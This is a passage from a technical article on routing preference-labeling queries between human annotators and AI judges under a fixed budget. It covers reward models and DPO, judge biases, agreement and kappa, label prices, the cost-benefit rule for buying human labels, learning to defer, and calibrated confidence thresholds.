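# Routing preference queries between human annotators and AI judges under a budget

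## Preference labels, AI judges and the budget

Routing preference queries means dividing labeling work between people and AI models when the budget is too small for people to do all of it. A preference query asks which of two or more outputs for the same prompt is better. Language model developers need many such answers to train their models and to check whether a new version is better than the last. A language model can answer these queries for a small fraction of the price of human labels, but it makes systematic mistakes. Hybrid schemes therefore combine human and AI labels in one dataset. They use a router, which is a rule or model that decides for each query whether to keep the AI's label or escalate, which usually means paying a person to answer.

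### From a query to a trained model

Summaries of Reddit posts are a common test bed. A model is prompted with a post and writes two summaries of it. An annotator reads the post and both summaries, then picks the better summary. The simplest record format contains the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one, but not whether the annotator hesitated.

Developers can use such records to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any single output a numerical score. The classic version uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person picks output A over output B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is 73%. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they train the language model by reinforcement learning.

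Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without the separate scorer. It makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For each record the training loss is −log σ(β(a − b)), where a is the log of the ratio between the chosen output's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the frozen copy, b is the same quantity for the rejected output, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

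In either method a wrong label enters the calculation exactly as a right one does, only with the two outputs swapped.

### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to answer preference queries or rate outputs. It receives the prompt, the outputs and instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a verdict, a score or a written critique, often combining a score with a rationale. Its answers to the same query vary from call to call. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, point out that some queries produce much more variation than others. Repeated scores for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" should barely change, while scores for an answer about effective leadership may vary widely.

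*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) asked its labeling judge about each pair 32 times, shuffling the order of the two outputs, and kept the majority verdict. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair matched the majority for general helpfulness, and 88.1% did for summaries. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

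AI judges tend to favor longer answers, they can favor whichever answer comes first (or second), and some favor text that resembles their own output. Shuffling the order addresses the position bias, but neither shuffling nor asking the judge 32 times corrects the other two. People have biases too, and Banerjee and colleagues cite evidence that an assertive tone sways human annotators. The difference that matters for a budget is that a single judge applies the same biases to every item in the dataset, whereas a pool of annotators has varied biases, some of which cancel out.

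### What agreement with humans measures

Researchers usually evaluate an AI judge by its agreement rate, the share of items on which its verdict matches a human's. This rate means little unless we also know how often humans agree with each other.

Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge that graded their finished models (a different model from the one that labeled their training data) against two of the paper's authors, who each labeled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with one 78% of the time and the other 66%. The paper's conclusion that the judge agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other seems fair. However, with 50 items, each figure has a margin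 of error of roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, so the ordering could easily change in a larger sample, and two authors of one paper are a poor sample of the public.

Raw agreement can be misleading because two annotators choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The 60% human agreement on summaries becomes a kappa of just 0.21. The correction can also reverse a ranking. On helpfulness, the grading judge and a second, larger judge agreed on 84% of items, more than the two humans did, yet their kappa was 0.44 against the humans' 0.58. Presumably both judges favored the same verdict heavily, so they would often agree by chance.

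A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by siding with the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. Two people drawn at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time. The judge's labels won't show that 30% of people prefer the other answer.

Whether that is a loss depends on the item. Hard items have a defensible right answer that is difficult to find, while contested items are ones where informed people disagree, so no single label represents them. Pooling votes reduces error on hard items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people rate the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Measured against reference labels, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%.

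Annotators disagree more on contested items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers mark German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. This is a classification task, but the same difficulty arises with preference queries. Pairs of annotators agreed on over 90% of comments in clear-cut topics and on only 56–69% in contested ones. An outside expert who relabeled 120 comments matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. This is decent evidence that the majority label is reproducible, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

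The same worry applies to written guidelines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, used annotators who followed predefined criteria for each item, and concedes that the resulting consistency may make the labels less representative of minority preferences. So a claim that a judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" needs to specify whether it agrees with one person, a majority, or a reference label that an expert or a rulebook produced.

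### The budget problem and current prices

A developer has N items, a human price, a judge price and a fixed sum B. In the simplest arrangement the judge labels everything and people relabel h items, so that

N × judge price + h × human price ≤ B.

Suppose a developer has $2,000 to label 10,000 items, and a label costs one cent from an AI judge and $1.30 from a person. Running the judge on every item costs $100. The remaining $1,900 buys 1,461 human labels, enough to cover about 15% of the items with one person each, or about 5% with three. In short, the items to route to people are those where a human label is likely to improve the result by more than it costs.

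Those two prices come from Banerjee and colleagues (November 2026), who estimate that a human-labeled pair costs $1.30 and an AI-made one costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. The cost ratio, the price of one judge label divided by the price of one human label, is a little under 0.01 for helpfulness. The human price is an estimate from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for some 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The AI price covers writing the two answers as well as judging them, but the 32 judge votes account for nearly all of it. A single vote on helpfulness cost about three hundredths of a cent.

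The price of a human label depends mostly on how long it takes and what the annotator is paid. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators needed 56 to 57 seconds of active time per preference judgment. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* says the recruitment platform recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges companies a fee of about 43% on top. At those rates, each judgment would cost about 27 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported 10 to 70 cents per pair. Fact-checking takes longer. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues completed 25.2 ratings an hour, which would cost 68 cents each at Prolific's rates.

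Asking annotators to explain their choices costs more than asking only for a verdict. When the *PERSONAJUDGE* evaluators also talked through their thinking, the time per item rose to about six minutes, or some $1.60 to $1.75. Annotators in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) earned about €15 an hour and were expected to compare six pairs of programs in that time, with written reasons, which comes to about €2.50 a pair. Specialists cost far more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, or about $67 for ten minutes.

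The prices of AI judges vary nearly as much. The table below assumes a query of 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and a reply of 500, with no discount for repeated prompts. The prices per million tokens come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, OpenAI's price list and, for the open model Qwen-3-32B, the rate that Banerjee and colleagues used.

| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | One verdict | 32 verdicts |
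|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0004 | $0.01 |
| Qwen-3-32B | $0.29 / $0.59 | $0.0007 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.008 | $0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.032 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.04 | $1.28 |

So AI labels are a hundred times cheaper than human labels only for some judges used in some ways. Thirty-two votes from the most expensive model here cost as much as the $1.30 human label and several times as much as a 27-cent one, and a model that reasons at length before answering would cost more. These figures exclude the cost of writing guidelines, training annotators and setting up the judge.

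*Skywork-Reward-V2* works through a $50,000 budget, assuming that a human label costs 50 cents, an AI label that draws on human-labeled examples costs 5 cents, and bulk automatic filtering costs 1 cent per pair. The whole budget would buy 100,000 human labels. The paper instead suggests 50,000 human labels, 500,000 AI labels and several million filtered pairs. The human and AI labels alone use up the $50,000, so the filtering puts the plan over budget, but its use of far more automatic labels than human ones is typical.

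### Three purposes of a label

The best use of the human share depends on what the labels are for.

When a developer uses preference labels to train a model, no single label matters much. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of records, but the model learns a repeated error, such as favoring longer responses. The developer can also drop a doubtful item, which is not possible when someone needs an answer on that item.

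When the goal is instead to estimate an average, typically a win rate (the share of prompts on which one model's output beats another's), a consistent bias in the judge is tolerable if its size is known. Suppose the judge gives the new model a win rate of 60% over 10,000 prompts, and on a random 500 of them the judge's win rate is five points higher than the human one. Subtracting those five points gives a corrected estimate of 55%. This works because the 500 prompts were chosen at random. If the developer had sent people only the items that were difficult for the judge, the gap on those items would not be a reliable estimate of the gap on the rest.

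A label may also be needed to decide a single item, such as whether a particular answer to a medical question is safe to show. Errors on other items can't cancel out an error on that one, so the budget should go to items where an error is likely and would have serious consequences.

The best allocation can change a lot depending on what the estimates are for. Saha and colleagues, who allocate judge calls rather than human labels, aim to keep the worst-estimated item as accurate as possible. The best rule for this gives each item calls in proportion to the variance of its scores. The textbook rule for estimating the average over all items uses the standard deviation instead. If one item's scores have four times the standard deviation of another's, the first rule gives it sixteen times as many calls and the second gives it four times as many.

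### Where routing came from, and its neighbors

Jain and colleagues trace routing to two lines of machine learning research. In selective classification, which they date to work by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, a classifier answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. For AI judges, coverage is the share of items on which the judge's label stands without escalation. Learning to defer, from Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, sends the abstentions to a person, so the system must account for that person's reliability as well as its own.

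AI feedback began as a replacement for human feedback. Bai and colleagues used it in *Constitutional AI* in 2022, and Harrison Lee and colleagues compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* in 2023. They estimated that a GPT-4 label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, a ratio of about 0.09.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) soon combined the two lines of work in *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*. They split a budget of 1,000 labels into 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5. In each round they picked a varied batch of items, used human labels for those the model in training was least certain about, and gave these labels to GPT-3.5 as examples. On all four tasks, the resulting models beat models trained only on human labels, even with three times as many of them. The tasks were financial and medical classification and question answering,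 which generally have a right answer, and the datasets' existing labels stood in for a human annotator. Preference queries are less likely to have a right answer, and existing labels are a weaker substitute for human annotators on them.

Routing is easy to confuse with two other ways of combining people and AI, averaging and assistance. In averaging, a human and a judge label the same item and a formula merges their votes. This may improve accuracy, but it saves nothing on those items because each still needs a human label. In assistance, a person makes the decision with an AI's help, so the label can reflect the AI's opinion as well as the person's. Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while raters who saw only its search results and evidence were better at judging when to trust it. A developer who shows annotators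 the judge's verdict on escalated items may therefore be paying for human labels that only repeat the judge's opinion.

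## When a human label is worth buying

A human label is worth buying when a person is more likely than the AI judge to be right, by a margin large enough to justify the extra cost. The required margin depends on what else the money could buy.

### The rule for one item

Let h be the probability that a human label on an item would be correct, and j the probability that the judge's label is correct. Replacing the judge's label with a human one adds h − j correct labels to the dataset on average, at an additional cost c. If the judge has already labeled every item, c is the full price of a human label. If the router chooses before calling the judge, c is the human price minus the judge's.

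With unlimited money, a developer would buy a human label wherever h is greater than j. With a fixed budget, the best plan is to rank the items by gain per dollar, (h − j)/c, and buy from the top until the money runs out. Call the gain per dollar of the last label bought λ. Every purchase gained at least λ per dollar, and no label further down the list would have gained more than that. The ranking therefore gives a rule that a router can apply to one item at a time:

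buy a human label if h − j > λ × c.

λ is the number of correct labels gained per dollar at the point where the budget runs out, so any other purchase is worthwhile only if it gains more per dollar. A larger budget lets the developer buy labels further down the list, which lowers λ. Once the developer can afford every label with a positive gain, λ is zero, and replacing more of the judge's labels would make the dataset worse.

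If the last affordable label costs $1.30 and raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, then λ is 0.15/1.30, or about 0.115 right labels per dollar. At that rate, a 27-cent label is worth buying if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3 percentage points. Ten minutes of an attorney's time, which costs $67, would have to add 7.7 right labels, which is impossible on a single item. Hiring the attorney makes sense only if mistakes matter more on legal items than on others, which the developer can express by multiplying h − j by a weight. If the attorney is 30 percentage points more likely than the judge to be right, a mistake on the legal item would have to be about 26 times as bad as an ordinary one to justify the cost.

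Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved a general version of this rule for choosing among language models. The best router picks the model with the highest expected quality − λ × cost, and the developer finds λ using a validation dataset. The router chooses randomly between tied models so that average spending matches the budget. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, reached the same kind of rule for dividing items between a model and people when the share people handle is capped. Their threshold never falls below zero, so the best policy leaves part of the human budget unspent if people have no advantage on the remaining items.

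Both proofs take the quality estimates as given, but in practice a router has to estimate h and j, and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that routing fails if the estimates are inaccurate. A developer who plans to buy one label per item should use the accuracy of individual raters for h. It is easy to use the accuracy of majority votes by mistake, and majority votes were right more often than individuals in the study by Jain and colleagues. Okati and colleagues show formally that the best policy depends on how much experts disagree about each item, and that a calculation using only their average answer is biased.

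The price λ need not stay fixed. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks product images for the retailer Wayfair. During training, λ rises when spending exceeds the target and falls when spending is below it. In this system, λ is the price of letting an AI model reason at length, and separate thresholds determine which images go to people. Sending a query to human reviewers can also delay later queries. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay, so a query worth escalating to idle experts may not be worth escalating when they have a backlog.

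### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 items and money for 200 human labels. On the contested items, "right" means matching the majority view.

| Items | Number | Judge right | Human right | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 93% | −2 points |
| Hard for the judge | 200 | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Contested | 200 | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The judge alone gets 570 + 120 + 110 = 800 items right. The developer can spend the 200 human labels in several ways.

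| Items sent to people | Right labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80% |
| 200 at random | 803.6 | 80.4% |
| The 200 where the judge is least certain | 800 | 80% |
| The 200 with the largest human advantage | 830 | 83% |

Random routing gains a little because people are 1.8 points better than the judge on average. Routing by the judge's uncertainty gains nothing, even though the uncertainty here is perfectly accurate, because the judge is least certain about the contested items, and a randomly chosen person does no better than the judge on those. A developer who kept routing by uncertainty would need 400 human labels to reach the 83% that the last router reaches with 200.

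At $1.30 a label, each policy that uses human annotators costs $260. Routing by human advantage costs about $9 for each additional correct label, compared with about $72 for random routing.

This depends on the router distinguishing hard items from contested ones, even though the judge is almost equally accurate on both. If the router mixed them up and sent 100 of each, accuracy would be 81.5%.

With more money, the developer could buy several votes on the same item. If people's mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right on 84% of the hard items, up from 75% with one vote, a gain of 4.7 points per extra label. Three votes would beat the judge by 1.2 points per label on an easy item and by only 0.8 on a contested one. Real gains would probably be smaller, since people tend to make some of the same mistakes. Still, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) found in *The Algorithmic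 Automation Problem* that concentrating human effort like this can help even when an algorithm is better on average. An algorithm that graded eye scans for diabetic damage had an error rate of about 4%, against 5.5% for doctors. Letting it handle some scans and dividing the doctors' time among the rest cut the rate to about 3.5%.

The contested items therefore come last even when the budget is large, and the router that does best in the table buys no human labels for them. This is a problem if the developer wants to know what the minority prefers. It happens because the scoring counts minority views as mistakes.

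A single human label can still be less accurate than a model's estimate when the target is the group's average opinion instead of the majority's choice. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) explains that one randomly chosen member gives an unbiased estimate of that average, but with an expected squared error equal to the variance of opinion within the group. The expected squared error of a model that predicts the group's view is its squared bias plus the variance of its own answers. The more people disagree, the easier it is for the model to have the lower error, and in the paper's tests one model estimate was about as good as the average of three to five people. This advantage holds only while the model's bias is small.

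### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

The accuracy of each source isn't enough to work out how much routing could gain, because it leaves open whether people and the judge make the same mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two quantities to describe this. The opportunity is the share of items where the human is right and the judge is wrong. The risk is the share where the human is wrong and the judge is right. Escalating an item of the first kind fixes a mistake, and escalating one of the second kind introduces a mistake. On all other items, accuracy is the same either way. So

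accuracy with routing = judge's accuracy + escalated opportunity − escalated risk,

where the last two terms include only items that the router sends to people.

An oracle router, which always picks a right label when either source has one, would escalate all of the opportunity and none of the risk:

oracle accuracy = judge's accuracy + opportunity.

Sending every query to people gives the human accuracy, which equals the judge's accuracy plus the opportunity minus the risk. The oracle therefore beats the judge by the opportunity and beats people by the risk, so it beats the better of the two by the smaller of these quantities. If the risk is zero, people are right whenever the judge is, and the only reason to use the judge is to save money.

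In the worked example, people would get 81.8% of the items right if they labeled everything. That makes them the better single source, so the risk is the oracle's lead over them. Its size depends on how the mistakes coincide within each group of items, which the table of accuracies doesn't show. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, the opportunity is 3%, the risk is 1.2% and the oracle scores 83%. If they are independent, the opportunity is 13.7%, the risk is 11.9% and the oracle scores 93.7%. If they overlap as little as possible, the opportunity is 20%, the risk is 18.2% and the oracle scores 100%.

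A router that knows only an item's group can't do better than 83% in any group. When mistakes are independent, the oracle's further 10.7 points come from knowing in advance whether a particular person or judge verdict will be right. On contested items, this depends largely on who picks up the task. A large gain therefore requires a large opportunity, but real routers may not be able to achieve that gain. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% with real raters, but the routers they tested captured little of it. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar gap when routing between two settings of one AI model. Their trained router scored 69.5% without human review, compared with 69.3% for the better setting alone and 79.1% for an oracle.

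People and AI working together could also do better than the oracle, which can only choose between two finished answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task in which the machine sees one clue and the person sees another. On some items, both may fail alone, but someone with both clues could succeed.

### Learning to defer

One way to build a router is to train a model to predict when the judge is right, train another to predict when the human is right, and compare the two predictions on each item. Learning to defer goes further by training the model that answers together with the router that decides whether to use its answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, proposed a loss that covers the whole system. With a cost for asking, the loss on each training item is

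(1 − s) × model's error + s × (human's error + cost of asking),

where s is 1 if the router defers to the human and 0 if it keeps the model's answer. Training adjusts both the model and the router to make the total as small as possible.

Earlier methods applied a fixed penalty to every abstention, which implicitly assumes that the human is equally reliable on every item. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass these cases to a doctor even if the doctor were worse at detecting them. The loss above would instead train it to classify them itself when the doctor is worse.

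It is still common to assume that human labels are always correct. Saketos and colleagues assume this of their experts, and Lyu and colleagues count every item that people reviewed as correct. If people were infallible, the best items to escalate would be those the judge is most likely to get wrong. In the worked example, those are the contested items, where human labels gain nothing.

There is a technical difficulty with the loss. A label is either right or wrong, so a small change to the model usually leaves the error unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating deferral as one more possible answer. For a preference query, the model would divide its probability among output A, output B and "defer". The loss on each item is

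−log p(right output) − log p(defer),

with the second term included only if the human label was right. They proved that, without limits on the data or the model, minimizing this loss leads to the best possible rule when asking is free, which is to defer if the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose A is the right output with probability 60%, and the human is right with probability 75%. The loss is lowest when the model gives A 34%, B 23% and "defer" 43%. Since "defer" has the highest probability, the item goes to the human.

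Training the two parts together helps because a model with limited capacity or little data can then concentrate on the items that people don't handle well. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for a system that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence. Preference queries don't divide so neatly into those people can answer and those they can't, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

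A developer who rents a judge from another company usually can't retrain it and can train only the router, but this may not hurt performance much. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved that the worst-case loss from training in two stages shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the router. Their proof covers classifiers with yes-or-no answers, but large language models are flexible.

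Whether or not the judge is trainable, the router has to learn how the judge's errors compare with human errors on the same items. Each training item therefore needs a judge label, a human label and a reference answer to check them against. Judge labels are cheap, so most of the cost comes from the human labels and reference answers. For preference queries, the reference would typically be an expert's verdict or the majority view of several people. That majority should exclude the person whose label the developer is testing, because including their label would inflate their measured accuracy.

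Labels collected during normal operation are a poor substitute, because people see only the items that the router escalates. Saketos and colleagues show that if a few lucky answers lead the router to overestimate the judge's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops escalating those items and never receives the labels that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far, so it keeps escalating until there is good evidence that the judge is reliable. A simpler precaution is to send people a small random sample of all items.

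Developers can also get more use out of a small set of human labels. In another image test, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images, and correct answers but no human labels for another 50,000. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict where people make mistakes, and used its predictions in place of the missing human labels in the larger set. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for an average annotator. The system that compared separately trained confidence scores was right 95.1% of the time, so it was no more accurate than an average annotator, although it reduced the number of images annotators had to label by about four-fifths.

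## Routing by the judge's confidence

The most common router uses only the judge's confidence in its own verdict. The router accepts the label if the confidence reaches a threshold and escalates the item to a human annotator if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.9, a verdict with a confidence of 0.95 is accepted, while one with 0.7 is escalated. A higher threshold lowers coverage and raises spending on human labels.

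Routing by confidence is a shortcut because confidence reflects only j, the judge's side of the rule h − j > λ × c. It can waste human labels on contested items, as in the worked example, but the developer doesn't need to collect data to model human mistakes.

A developer can set the threshold to fit a budget or to meet a reliability target. If the budget covers human labels for 15% of the items, the developer can escalate the 15% with the lowest confidence. This fixes the cost but does not guarantee how reliable the accepted labels will be. To meet a reliability target, the developer can find the lowest threshold at which the accepted labels are reliable enough, then pay for human labels on however many items fall below it.

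### Where the confidence comes from

The cheapest source of a confidence score is token probability. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B", the developer can look up the probabilities of the two letters. If A has 83% and B has 17%, the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.83. Some companies don't provide these probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

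Any judge model can be prompted to state its confidence as a number next to its verdict, for example from 0 to 100. Older models tended to give the same few high, round numbers whether they were right or wrong.

A developer can also ask the same question several times and use the winner's share of the votes as the confidence, at several times the price. Two calls can be enough if they show the outputs in opposite orders. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the token probabilities from both orders. If a judge gives output A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first but only 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, a low confidence that neither call would have revealed on its own.

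*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a more elaborate version called simulated annotators. In each call, the judge sees a few preferences that one real annotator expressed on other items and predicts that annotator's choice on the new one. With five annotators, this takes five calls. The developer averages the probabilities for each option across the calls and uses the higher average as the confidence, which is low if the simulated annotators disagree.

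None of these methods detects a bias that affects every call in the same way, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 verdicts at 0.65, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.6 in the second, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

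Confidence ranks verdicts well when right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The judge in the example scores 0.62.

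A judge can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a judge is right 75% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.75, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a router can't use its confidence to decide which queries to send to humans. Another judge with the same accuracy might give 0.99 to every right verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its calibration error would be about 0.24, but a threshold of 0.985 would separate right from wrong perfectly. A developer who tunes the threshold on labeled items therefore needs a judge that ranks its right verdicts above its wrong ones. Calibration matters if the developer reads the confidences as probabilities or uses them as j in the rule for one item.

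### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

In Jung and colleagues' method, the developer first sets α, the highest rate at which accepted labels may disagree with people, and δ, the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the developer wants at least 85% agreement and tolerates a 10% chance of falling short.

The developer then needs a calibration set, a random sample of items with human labels. The judge also gives a verdict and a confidence score for each item. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in most of their tests. The developer starts with a very strict threshold, then counts how many calibration items the router would accept and how often the judge disagrees with the human label on those items.

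The observed disagreement rate isn't enough, because a small sample may look good by luck. So the developer calculates an upper bound on the true rate. If k of n accepted items are disagreements, the bound is the largest rate R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

The bound is the highest true rate at which a result this good would have at least a 10% chance. If the bound is at or below α, the threshold passes and the developer tries a looser one. When a threshold fails, the developer stops and uses the last one that passed.

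Here is an example with 200 calibration items, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1.

| Lowest accepted confidence | Items accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 12.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 80 | 7 | 8.8% | 14.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 120 | 13 | 10.8% | 15.4% | Fail |
| 0.80 | 150 | 19 | 12.7% | – | Not tested |

At 0.85, the observed disagreement rate is well under 15%, but the threshold still fails. If the true rate were 15%, a sample of 120 would have 13 or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% the developer allowed. The developer therefore uses 0.90 and accepts about 40% of the items. A larger calibration set would bring the bounds closer to the observed rates and might allow a looser threshold. To pass here, a threshold must also accept at least 15 calibration items, even if there are no disagreements.

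The order of the tests matters. A developer who tried a hundred thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed would have up to a hundred chances to accept, by luck, one that is too loose. This procedure can select a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with the human label on at least a fraction 1 − α of the items it accepts. This guarantee requires the calibration items and the later items to be independent draws from the same source. The human label is the majority vote when several people labeled an item, and otherwise one person's choice.

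The method extends to a cascade of judges. The cheapest judge evaluates every item, and the items below its threshold go to the next judge. The developer calibrates each judge only on the items that the earlier ones passed on, and divides δ equally among the judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each test uses about 0.033. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so if each is below α, the cascade's rate is too. Items that the last judge doesn't accept get no label, and in a hybrid scheme they would go to people.

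### Results with the judges of 2024

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges. These models are long outdated, so the results are now more useful for assessing the procedure than the judges. On AlpacaEval, a set of answers to varied instructions, GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.642. Simulated annotators improved these to 0.095 and 0.723. Mistral-7B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance, and simulated annotators raised it to 0.632.

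However, simulating real people may not have contributed much to the improvement. As a check, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same example items with randomly assigned preferences. This produced most of the improvement, with a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705. Showing the judge some examples and averaging over several prompts seems to have helped more than the preferences themselves.

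The main test used Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement and randomly split the data into calibration and test items 1,000 times.

| How the threshold was set | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no threshold | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed rate within the limit | 60.9% | 54.4% |
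| Three-judge cascade, upper bound within the limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the result of taking the judge's confidence at face value, and the third shows the result of making no allowance for chance. The cascade met the target about 90% of the time, in line with its guarantee. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, and the two cheaper judges gave the rest.

With five simulated annotators, though, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4-turbo once per item. With one, it cost 34% less than GPT-4-turbo alone, and coverage was still 60.9%.

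The method still met its agreement target in over 90% of runs when the calibration and test items contained answers from different chatbots, which matters because developers often want to judge a new model. But coverage fell from 91.4% at a 75% target to 55.4% at 85% and 31.8% at 90%.

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena items. The average share of people who sided with the majority was 0.815 on items the cascade abstained on and 0.902 on items it accepted. Three to five people choosing at random would average between 0.69 and 0.75, so 0.815 reflects less agreement than it seems to. Confidence routing therefore tends to escalate the items people disagree on more, where a single human label helps least.

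### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted items, so the judge can still perform poorly on one type of item. If it agrees with people on 90% of 800 accepted chat items and 65% of 200 accepted coding items, the average is 85%. Agreement could also be low for particular languages or groups of users.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with a simpler way of setting thresholds. Their router accepted confident verdicts from JEV, a cheap commercial judge that outputs only a probability for each label, and sent the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose the threshold on a mixed sample of 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but often hard to identify. On new pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the router was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol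 alone, but on JudgeBench it was 4.8 points less accurate.

A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each type of item, but each threshold needs its own calibration set. With ten types, 100 labels per type and $1.30 per label, calibration alone would cost $1,300.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the cost of labeling the escalated items. At the 63.2% coverage that the cascade achieved on Chatbot Arena, a developer with 10,000 items would have to escalate 3,680 of them. At $1.30 each, the human labels would cost $4,784, more than twice the $2,000 budget in the earlier example. The developer would have to lower the target or leave many items unlabeled. The guarantee doesn't cover the human labels either, so the complete dataset could agree with the majority less than 85% of the time.

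### Retests and a looser guarantee

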